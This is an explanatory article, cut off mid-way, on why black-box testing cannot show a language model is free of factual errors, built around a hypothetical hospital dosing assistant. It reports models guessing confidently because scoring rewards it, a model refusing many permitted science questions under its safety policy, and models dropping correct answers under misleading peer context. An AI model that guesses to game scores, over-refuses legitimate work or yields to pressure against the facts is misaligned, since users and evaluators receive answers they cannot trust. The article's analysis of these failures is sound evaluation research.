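# Limits of black-box testing for detecting factual errors in language models

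## What a black-box test of a language model consists of

Black-box testing means judging a system only by giving it inputs and examining its outputs. To test a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the tester asks it questions and marks the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reported in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors of the most advanced models had so far worked mainly in this way. The method is cheap, and anyone who can send the model a question can use it. But it is hard to show this way that a model is free of factual errors, meaning false statements about the world, because correct answers to some questions are weak evidence that the model would answer others correctly. How weak the evidence is depends partly on how these models work and partly on what a test has to contain.

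### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step, the model takes in the text so far, including any of the answer already written, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text for the next step, and no part of this process checks whether the finished sentence is true.

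The probability of token i is p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), where z_i is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for escalating the case, 14.2% for asking for clarification and 1.9% for denying the request. A decoder that draws at random from those probabilities will deny the request about once in fifty runs on the same message. The chance of a denial falls to 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at a temperature of 2. Because each token feeds into the next step, one unlikely draw can change the rest of the answer.

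A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but the same mechanism could also produce differences that matter. The texts varied because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. Making the order independent of the batch made all 1,000 texts identical but slowed generation. The number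 and version of the graphics processors also affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, especially in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working in which a small early difference can grow.

Providers may also replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. Earlier test results then describe a different model from the one now in use.

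Each answer a tester records is one draw from several possible answers. If a model answers a question wrongly 2% of the time, a tester who asks once has a 98% chance of marking the model correct.

Some ordinary software stores facts in a form that people can check. A dose calculator, for example, may contain a table with one row per drug, which a pharmacist can proofread. A language model's code contains no such table. It is a fairly short set of instructions for multiplying and adding, the same for every question. Whatever the model has learned about drugs or physicists is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted.

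Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for where two small open models retrieve a fact. They gave a model the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which it completes with "German". Then they ran the sentence again, replacing the model's internal representation of the name at chosen layers (the successive stages of the computation) with values from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still produced "German", it could do without those layers. For most facts, the model needed several layers, often with dispensable ones in between. Most facts could also be retrieved using at least one alternative set of layers.

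Some evidence points partly the other way. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes single neurons that each give access to facts about one person or thing. When the researchers suppressed such a neuron in the open model Qwen2.5, the model became much worse at retrieving facts about that entity but stayed near normal on others. Knowledge may therefore be less spread out than the layer experiments suggest. But a neuron that gives access to all the facts about Angela Merkel does not list them individually, with an entry for her mother tongue, for example, so a reviewer cannot check it like a table.

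### Black-box testing and white-box access

The professional definitions of black-box testing are older than language models. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), defines it as testing "without reference to the internal structure of the component or system". The glossary entry *black box testing* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes a slightly stronger version, in which the tester has no knowledge of that structure. Under the first definition, a developer with full access to a model still performs a black-box test if she grades only its answers.

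White-box access gives a tester access to a model's weights and internal activations as well as its outputs. Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, so unlike the weights, they change with every question. Casper and colleagues also include the ability to retrain the model a little and see what changes. They place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. It lets the tester see some internal information, such as token probabilities. They use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to documents about how the developer built the model and what data went into it. White-box access allows methods that are impossible with questions alone, such as looking for internal signs that an answer is unreliable.

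*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model, but also the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields evidence about the system in use. A commercial assistant usually combines a model with standing instructions, and perhaps a document store and filters that block certain answers. A black-box test exercises all of these together, as a user would, so the tester can't tell which part a bad answer came from.

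The ISTQB glossary also lists "specification-based testing" as a synonym for black-box testing. In ordinary software, a tester who ignores the inside of a program relies on a specification, a document that sets out what the program should do. No developer has written one that lists the right answer to every question a language model might get, so the tester often has no full description of correct behaviour to check the model against.

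### What a factual error is

A factual error is a false statement by the model about the world, whether or not the model states it confidently. "The capital of Australia is probably Sydney" is therefore an error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) use a narrower rule in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They distinguish "X is likely true" from "X is true" and would judge the hedged version only if it included something checkable, such as a percentage. The broader rule seems safer where people may act on the answer.

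Finding a factual error requires comparing the model's answer with the facts, which can change after the model is trained. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, the model answers Tokyo. This answer agreed with its training data but was false by the end of 2024, because Paris had since held the Games.

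Other faults require other comparisons. An answer is unfaithful when it contradicts a document the user has supplied. Liu and colleagues describe a summary that says a company exceeded analysts' expectations when the article says it missed them; a tester needs only the article to detect the error. An unfaithful answer can still be true. In another of Bang and colleagues' examples, the supplied document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is the real location but contradicts the document.

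A reasoning error is a bad step from one statement to the next. A model may state correctly that Feynman was born in May 1918 and died in February 1988, but then subtract incorrectly and conclude that he lived to 79. Here the reasoning error has produced a factual error, and a tester who sees only the final number can't tell whether the model got a date or the subtraction wrong. Two bad steps can also cancel out and leave a true answer.

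People use the word "hallucination" for all of these. According to Liu and colleagues, it first referred to machine translations unrelated to the source text, then to content in summaries that the source did not support, and later to false statements in general. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the subject, sorts hallucinations into factual ones, failures of faithfulness and logical fallacies. Bang and colleagues want to narrow the term to conflicts with the training data or the input, which would exclude the outdated Tokyo answer.

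Researchers also disagree about how to subdivide hallucinations. Bang and colleagues call a conflict with the supplied text "intrinsic", while Fraunhofer IKS's *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability* calls the misreporting of supplied information "extrinsic" and uses "intrinsic" for reasoning errors. A claim that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40%, an example from Liu and colleagues, is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the seller specifies which kind of error fell. The term "factual error" is easier to define than "hallucination".

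### Input, test oracle and failure criterion

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues write that to test is "to stimulate a system and observe its response". The stimulus is the input, and the response is the output. To interpret the output, the tester also needs a test oracle and a failure criterion. The oracle is the source the tester uses to judge whether an output is correct, such as a manual, an older system or a specialist. The failure criterion is a rule, fixed before testing, that determines which outputs count as failures. The two are distinct because an output can be slightly incorrect and still acceptable.

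The input, the oracle and the failure criterion are all easy to specify for a thermostat. Suppose its specification requires the heating to come on below 19.5 °C and go off above 20.5 °C. The input is the air temperature at the sensor, which the tester sets by putting the device in a climate chamber at, say, 18 °C. The oracle is the specification plus a good thermometer, which together determine that the heating should be on. The failure criterion might be that the heating has not come on within one minute. A thermostat that takes five seconds would then pass, despite departing slightly from the ideal.

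The tester can then go from 5 °C to 35 °C and back in half-degree steps in about a day. Because the device has only one sensor and one switch, correct results at 18 °C and 18.5 °C also make a fault at 18.2 °C unlikely.

Each part of a black-box test is harder with a language model. The input can be any text, so there is no ordered range of values to test from one end to the other. The output is also text, so the oracle has to interpret an answer before judging whether it is right. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (Hudson, Jit and colleagues, 2024) notes that the failure criterion depends on what the system is for. In its example of a customer-service model, a polite answer with wrong information is incorrect, and so is a valid answer delivered rudely.

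### The hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about drug doses. The assistant uses an outside company's language model, which the hospital reaches over a network and cannot inspect, so the hospital's tests are black-box tests. Staff send 10,000 queries a day. The hospital will accept at most one dangerously wrong dose per 100,000 answers, which at that volume means one every ten days, or about 36 a year. This limit applies to the questions staff actually ask, in the proportions they ask them, so a good score on somebody else's exam questions doesn't show that the assistant meets it.

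A tester might ask a language model how much of a certain antibiotic a child weighing 20 kg should receive per dose. If the hospital's formulary, its official list of drugs and doses, gives 15 mg per kilogram, the right answer is 300 mg. This test case looks almost as simple as the thermostat. The input is the question, the oracle is the formulary and a multiplication, and an answer of 3,000 mg fails under any sensible criterion.

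A nurse may type the question in shorthand, misspell the drug, or mention three messages earlier that the child's kidneys are failing. In that last case, the standard entry may no longer apply, and a pharmacist's judgement would replace it as the oracle. The criterion also has gaps, because someone must decide how to score 330 mg, 30 mg (which may leave an infection untreated), and an abstention, a reply in which the model declines to answer or states that it does not know.

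An answer that gives 300 mg but omits a warning the nurse needed contains no false statement, so it is not a factual error in the strict sense. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026), based on experience with an assistant in clinical research software, puts such omissions in the same risk category as factual errors if a competent expert would consider the missing fact necessary. A hospital that agrees has to include omissions explicitly in its failure criterion.

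The hospital faces three difficulties in testing whether the model meets its limit of one in 100,000. Testers cannot count dangerous errors until someone defines which wrong doses are dangerous and which are tolerable. Staff can word their questions in far more ways than any test could cover, and a correct answer to one wording does not guarantee a correct answer to another. The model also states a wrong dose as fluently as a right one, so testers cannot recognize the error from the wording of the answer alone.

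## Deciding what counts as a failure

Engineers call a program correct or incorrect only in relation to its specification. Rounding 2.5 to 2, for example, is correct if the specification requires rounding halves to the nearest even number, but incorrect if it requires rounding them up. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the methods of software reliability engineering to language models and acknowledges that "there is no specification for LLMs". Without one, testers usually count factual errors, or departures from an expert's answer, as failures. The paper leaves the full definition of a failure open and treats reliability as conditional on the tester's failure definition and scoring process. An error rate therefore has no definite meaning unless the failure criterion is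 stated.

Tools that catch errors are also hard to design without a definition of hallucination. For this reason, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to begin with a rigorous definition.

A hospital's formulary works as a specification for a small range of facts. For a specification to cover everything people ask a model, someone would have to list every true statement, keep the list up to date and rule on every dispute. So the tester has to write a failure criterion for one use, and ordinary questions soon expose gaps in it.

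### Six hard cases

The hospital might consider three failure criteria for its assistant. Under a false-statement criterion, an answer fails if it contains any false statement. Under a wrong-dose criterion, it fails if it gives a dose that differs from the formulary's. Under a harmful-dose criterion, it fails only if it gives a wrong dose that could injure the patient.

A nurse asks for the usual infant dose of a drug that is unsafe for infants. The assistant passes under all three criteria if it points this out. If it instead replies "5 mg per kilogram", it fails under the harmful-dose criterion. Whether it fails under the false-statement criterion is less clear, because the reply accepts the nurse's false assumption without stating it. The formulary lists no infant dose to compare with, so the wrong-dose criterion must also count any dose as wrong when the formulary gives none.

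Answers that correct a false premise can also get inconsistent grades from a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a model judge grade each answer ten times. Correct answers that also corrected an assumption in the question were among those whose grades varied most.

Facts can change after training. Suppose the hospital lowers the standard dose of a painkiller on Monday and the assistant states the old dose on Tuesday. The answer is now false, so it fails under the false-statement and wrong-dose criteria. Whether it fails under the harmful-dose criterion depends on why the hospital lowered the dose. Someone comparing models might excuse the error because the model could not have learned of the change. But the patient still gets the wrong dose, so a hospital should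 judge answers against the formulary in force on the day of the question.

Experts may disagree about the correct answer. For example, one respected guideline might recommend five days of an antibiotic and another seven, with the formulary following the first. An answer of seven days then fails under the wrong-dose criterion if the length of the course counts as part of the dose, although many specialists would defend it. It passes under the harmful-dose criterion if both courses are safe. Under the false-statement criterion, the result depends on the wording, because "some guidelines recommend seven days" is true, while "the correct course is seven days" presents a disputed matter as settled.

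Rounding raises a smaller version of the same problem. At 15 mg per kilogram, a child weighing 18.7 kg should receive 280.5 mg. An answer of 280 mg is slightly off, but no nurse would measure the missing half-milligram. Haas and colleagues therefore include an acceptable range in the answer key. They require an exact match for counts up to 50, allow about 1% either way for most quantities up to 10,000, and allow about 5% for larger ones. On the 1,073 questions they had at that stage, this change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

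With a 1% tolerance, an answer of 280 mg passes both the false-statement and wrong-dose criteria. An answer of 300 mg is 7% too high and fails both, though for most antibiotics it would pass the harmful-dose criterion. Drugs with a narrow margin between an effective and a toxic dose need tighter limits, so no single percentage works for every drug in the formulary.

The most dangerous answer may contain no false statement. Suppose a nurse mentions that a patient takes methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, and asks for the standard dose of the antibiotic trimethoprim. The assistant gives the right dose but does not mention that taking the two drugs together can fatally damage the bone marrow. This answer passes all three criteria and fails only under a rule that also covers omissions, as Zhou's does.

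*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to grade omissions. For each question about an image, human annotators listed the facts that an answer must include. A model then judged separately whether the answer covered those facts and whether it contradicted anything known. When Cheng and colleagues checked the model's judgments against human raters, they set the threshold for adequate coverage at half the essential facts. A hospital would have to require every critical warning, since an answer could meet that threshold and still omit a fatal drug interaction.

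An abstention contains no false statement and no dose, so it passes under all three criteria. But an assistant that always abstained would have a perfect record and be useless, so the hospital also needs to limit how often the assistant may abstain.

Partial abstentions are harder to classify. Haas and colleagues instruct graders to mark an answer "not attempted" if it offers several candidates without choosing one. "Either 300 mg or 3,000 mg" would get that grade, even though it presents a tenfold overdose as a reasonable option. A hospital would probably call it a failure.

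### One set of answers, several error rates

Imagine that the hospital's pharmacists grade 1,000 answers from the assistant. The figures are invented.

| What the pharmacists found | Answers |
|---|---|
| True and complete | 940 |
| Right dose, with a false statement about something else | 22 |
| Wrong dose, harmless | 9 |
| Wrong dose that could harm the patient | 3 |
| True, but missing a critical warning | 6 |
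| Abstention | 20 |

The error rate is 3.4% under the false-statement criterion, 1.2% under the wrong-dose criterion and 0.3% under the harmful-dose criterion. At 10,000 queries a day with the same mix of answers, that would be 340, 120 or 30 failures a day.

Smaller decisions also change the failure rate. Counting the six missing warnings with the harmful doses triples the rate from 0.3% to 0.9%. If a second pharmacist thinks that two of the nine "harmless" doses could hurt someone, the harmful-dose rate rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. Counting abstentions as well as false statements gives 5.4%. A seller could advertise 0.3% and a critic could cite 5.4%, both counted correctly. The hospital should therefore choose its criterion before anyone sees the answers.

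The hospital's limit of one dangerously wrong dose per 100,000 answers corresponds to the harmful-dose criterion, and this assistant's rate is 300 times that limit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability (how often a system fails) from safety (whether its failures cause unacceptable harm). By their definitions, an assistant that often named the wrong manufacturer but never gave a dangerous answer would be unreliable but safe. The hospital's limit is a safety requirement, but as worded it does not cover missing warnings.

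### How benchmarks score errors and abstentions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Benchmarks for factual accuracy leave out many hard cases. Cheng and colleagues describe a suite of four tests from Google. For the test of recall from memory, they kept only questions with one undisputed answer that does not change over time. For the test of web search, three people had to agree that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. Haas and colleagues also removed questions on which sources gave more than one answer. Excluding such questions makes grading more consistent, but developers then learn little from the scores about how a model handles new or disputed dosing advice.

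Benchmarks also differ in how much of an answer they check. Haas and colleagues told their model judge to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the answer key. In the image test, by contrast, one answer included all four essential facts about a mural but still failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature. A different model led that test on each measure. Gemini 3 Pro most often covered the essential facts, GPT-5 mini most often avoided contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often did both, in 46.9% of its answers.

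Different ways of counting abstentions cause larger shifts in results. Haas and colleagues grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their score, F1 = 2ac / (a + c), is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model answers correctly (a) and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly (c), so it is low if either figure is low. In their 2025 results, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions. Among thirteen models, it came ninth on a, with 19.2%, second on c, with 54.1%, and seventh on F1, with 28.3. It answered about 16% of all questions incorrectly, compared with about 44% for the overall leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

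Cheng and colleagues use plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, as their main measure. On recall from memory, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.0% and its GPT-5 scored 55.7%. Counting only attempted questions, GPT-5 led by 64.3% to 58.2%, because it had declined more often.

The same effect appears with the models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests recall in fields that include health, law and software engineering. Its net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives zero for an abstention. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect answers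 among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%.

These figures imply how often each model is wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it must answer about 22% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answers about 58.6% correctly and 4.6% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also nearly five times as many wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon is outside the top three on net score, so it must answer fewer than half the questions correctly.

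The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and the other 5% incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains. A model that answers 40% correctly, answers 12% incorrectly and abstains on 48% has a rate of 20%, although it makes more than twice as many errors. A hospital should ask for the percentage of all questions that a model answers incorrectly.

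The same split between leaders appeared when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version of the benchmark in November 2025. Grok 4 from xAI had the highest accuracy, and Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. The leading models then scored only slightly above zero on the combined measure. Scores have risen a great deal since, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

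Some testers try to prevent abstentions. The research group Epoch AI runs the questions of Haas and colleagues and, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, has since August 2026 told models that they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for errors. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. The new instruction cut the average abstention rate from 15% to under 1% among the models Epoch AI retested. This makes it easier to compare what models know, but it doesn't show whether they would abstain when unsure. Because one added instruction can change how often a model abstains, the hospital has to test the assistant with the instructions it will actually use.

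Models also refuse questions because of their developers' safety policies. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes results from the testing company Vals AI on a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused. When the refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th.

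### Why models guess

Right-or-wrong scoring may itself encourage factual errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue this in two parts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The first part covers pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and the second covers post-training, in which developers turn this base model into an assistant.

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. To prove this, they compare writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether one is valid. They divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. They then imagine a test in which a classifier has to tell the two apart, with half the items being valid statements from the training distribution and half picked at random from E.

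Any language model can act as this classifier. It labels a statement valid if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that classifies badly is giving too much probability to errors or too little to valid statements, and the proof turns this into a minimum error rate for the text it writes:

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_IIV is the share of items it misclassifies in the "Is-It-Valid" test. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For the statements that the model labels valid, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their share of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining,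 because otherwise the model could improve its fit to the text by scaling those probabilities up or down.

The classifier has to fail on facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, and the dose of a rarely used drug may be similar. For such facts, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The full theorem subtracts 2/|E| + (35 + 6 ln N)/√N + δ from this minimum, where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates, the terms other than δ come to about two percentage points, which leaves a minimum of about 18% before subtracting δ.

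Errors also come from falsehoods in the training text and from using models poorly suited to a task. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

Kalai and colleagues point out that errors are not inevitable in a finished product, since a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. They think confident errors survive post-training largely because of how developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks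 that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model with a 95% chance of being right expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer. At 90% it expects exactly zero, and at 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point and should abstain.

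Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such targets to the main existing benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while those benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Testers could also vary the target t and check whether a model abstains more as it rises.

The net score on AA-Omniscience has a penalty of one point, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Applying other penalties to the shares worked out above for the two leading models gives these scores per 100 questions:

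| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points (t = 0) | 68 | 58.6 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
| 9 points (t = 0.9) | −130 | 17 |

The models' ranking changes at a penalty of about half a point. Neither model answered under a nine-point penalty, and Claude Fable 5.1 might have abstained more often under one. Still, someone who has to act on the answers without checking them would have good reason to prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

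### Objections to the proposal

A confidence target helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 95% confident in a group of answers of which only 70% are right. At t = 0.9 it will give those answers and lose an average of two points per question. The penalty discourages low-confidence guesses, but the model will still give a wrong dose if it has learned that dose and has high confidence in it.

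Kalai and colleagues support their account of post-training with a proof about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but they report no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced a model's errors. Epoch AI's figures suggest that grading is only part of the explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, although their developers face much the same public benchmarks. Developers evidently have considerable freedom to train a cautious model.

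The proposal also gives every error the same penalty. If the right dose is 300 mg, answers of 330 mg and 3,000 mg would both lose nine points at t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not reflect the size of an error. They consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application and its users.

A hospital could set such penalties because it knows its application, but they would be extreme. If it wanted the assistant to answer only when the chance of a dangerous error was below one in 100,000, t would be 0.99999 and the penalty 99,999 points. The result of a 1,000-question test would then depend almost entirely on whether the assistant made even one dangerous error.

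### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no maximum rate of factual errors and lets providers choose suitable metrics. If it applied to the assistant with the 1,000 invented answers, the provider might declare 99.7% accuracy under the harmful-dose criterion or 96.6% under the false-statement criterion. A buyer would have to read the metric's definition to know that both figures describe the same product.

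The article covers high-risk systems. A general-purpose model is not high-risk just because someone could use it in a hospital, but a dose assistant could qualify if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the amended timetable.

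Guidance for health care is no more specific about factual errors. Zhou looked at guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, the World Health Organization's framework for AI in health, and emerging standards for managing AI risks. These documents describe what developers must demonstrate, including robustness and continued monitoring, but not how to test a feature built on a language model. The hospital therefore chose both its limit of one dangerous dose in 100,000 answers and its definition of "dangerous" itself.

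## The size of the input space

Once the hospital has a failure criterion, it has to choose which questions to ask the assistant, because it can't ask them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, different strings of twenty tokens, and twenty tokens is only about fifteen English words.

Nearly all of those strings are gibberish that no nurse would ever type, so a fairer count includes only questions that make sense. Suppose the formulary lists 2,000 drugs, and the right dose can depend on 5 age bands, 4 levels of kidney function and 3 levels of liver function. The patient also takes one of the 1,999 other drugs, and a nurse might word the question in 10 ways. The number of cases is

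2,000 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 1,999 × 10 = 2,398,800,000

or about 2.4 billion. Running them one after another at five seconds each would take 380 years. Staff sending 10,000 queries a day would need more than 650 years to ask each question once.

Even this count is low, because it leaves out the patient's weight, the illness and whether the drug is given by mouth or by injection. Many hospital patients also take more than two drugs, and allowing for a third multiplies the total by about a thousand.

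Companies that test real products face the same growth. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) point out that eight features of a request with five possible values each produce more than 390,000 combinations, which would take over 20 days to test at five seconds per test. For an in-car assistant that recommends restaurants and other places, the researchers, most of them at BMW, listed 13 features, including cuisine, price, politeness and misheard words. These gave 11,664,000 combinations.

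### How testers shrink an input space

Ordinary software has huge input spaces too. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. Rather than try them all, testers divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should handle in the same way, and test one or two members of each. Suppose a dose calculator gives the full dose when a measure of kidney function is 60 or more, half the dose from 30 to 59, and no dose below 30. Tests at 75, 45 and 15 cover the three classes. Programmers often write "more than" when they mean "at least", so a careful tester also tests the boundary values 29, 30, 59 and 60.

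Some faults appear only when two factors occur together, such as old age and poor kidney function. To find them, testers choose a set of cases in which every pair of values from different factors appears at least once. With three yes-or-no settings, four well-chosen tests cover every pair, while covering every full combination takes eight. The reduction is usually much larger with more factors, but factors with many values limit it. The hospital has 2,000 × 1,999 ordered pairs of drugs, so it would need at least 3,998,000 tests. That is 600 times fewer than 2.4 billion, but at five seconds each they would still take 231 days.

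This assumes that the system handles all inputs in a class alike. In the dose calculator, a programmer can see that 45 and 46 go through the same line of code, so if the line is right for one, it is right for the other. A language model has no separate line of code for each class. A pharmacist would read "amoxicillin dose, 20 kg child" and "how much amoxicillin for a kid who weighs 20 kilos?" as the same question, but the model receives two different lists of tokens, and nothing in its code guarantees the same answer. Only experiments can show how often the answers agree.

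### Rewording the question

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and had a model rewrite each in several ways. They discarded rewordings that stayed too close to the original and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks in 92–98% of cases. Thirteen models answered every version, with the decoder set to remove random variation.

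Rewording the questions hardly changed the average score. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3% of 1,129 short factual questions in their original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. Individual answers were much less stable. Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and 29.7% of the questions received at least two different grades across wordings. For 13.9% of the questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. The average stayed steady because the model gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

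Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and an abstention, which matters less to a hospital than a change from right to wrong. A few probably come from rewordings that altered the meaning, or from the rounding effects that make models' outputs vary even at temperature zero. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, and in the same experiments larger models and models that reasoned at length were more consistent. But high accuracy did not remove the problem, since GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, yet its grades varied across wordings on 15% of the problems.

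Faghih and colleagues also measured the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording. This share was consistently lower than the ordinary score, and it is closer to what a hospital needs, since the hospital can't choose how a nurse will phrase a question.

Scores on multiple-choice tests fell more clearly. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five rewordings of each of about 53,000 questions. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, but their scores dropped. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports losses of 6 to 10 percentage points for two small models on reworded science questions, with the largest loss on the easier of two sets. One possible reason is that the models had seen the original wordings in training. A benchmark may therefore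 help a hospital choose between two models while overstating how well either will answer its staff's questions.

### Adding context

Text before a question can change a model's answer to it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

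That fall comes from a pilot study. The main experiments used four models and two kinds of context. One kind asserted a wrong answer, and the other contained only true statements about something else, such as facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer is Newton. When the prompt included remarks from simulated peers, accuracy on questions the models had always answered correctly fell by roughly 11 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model and the group of questions.

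Xu and colleagues also asked the models related questions about each fact. Qwen3 lost 17.6 points on the facts whose related questions it answered best and 28.8 points on those where it answered them worst. Asking related questions gives some information about how stable an answer is, which is consistent with the idea of an equivalence class. But a loss of 17.6 points in the better group is far too large for a tester to treat one correct answer as representative of the rest.

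A nurse can supply this kind of context by writing "the night doctor thought it was 30 mg, is that right?" or by having discussed a different antibiotic in the previous ten messages. The count of 2.4 billion doesn't include either case.

### Changing the language

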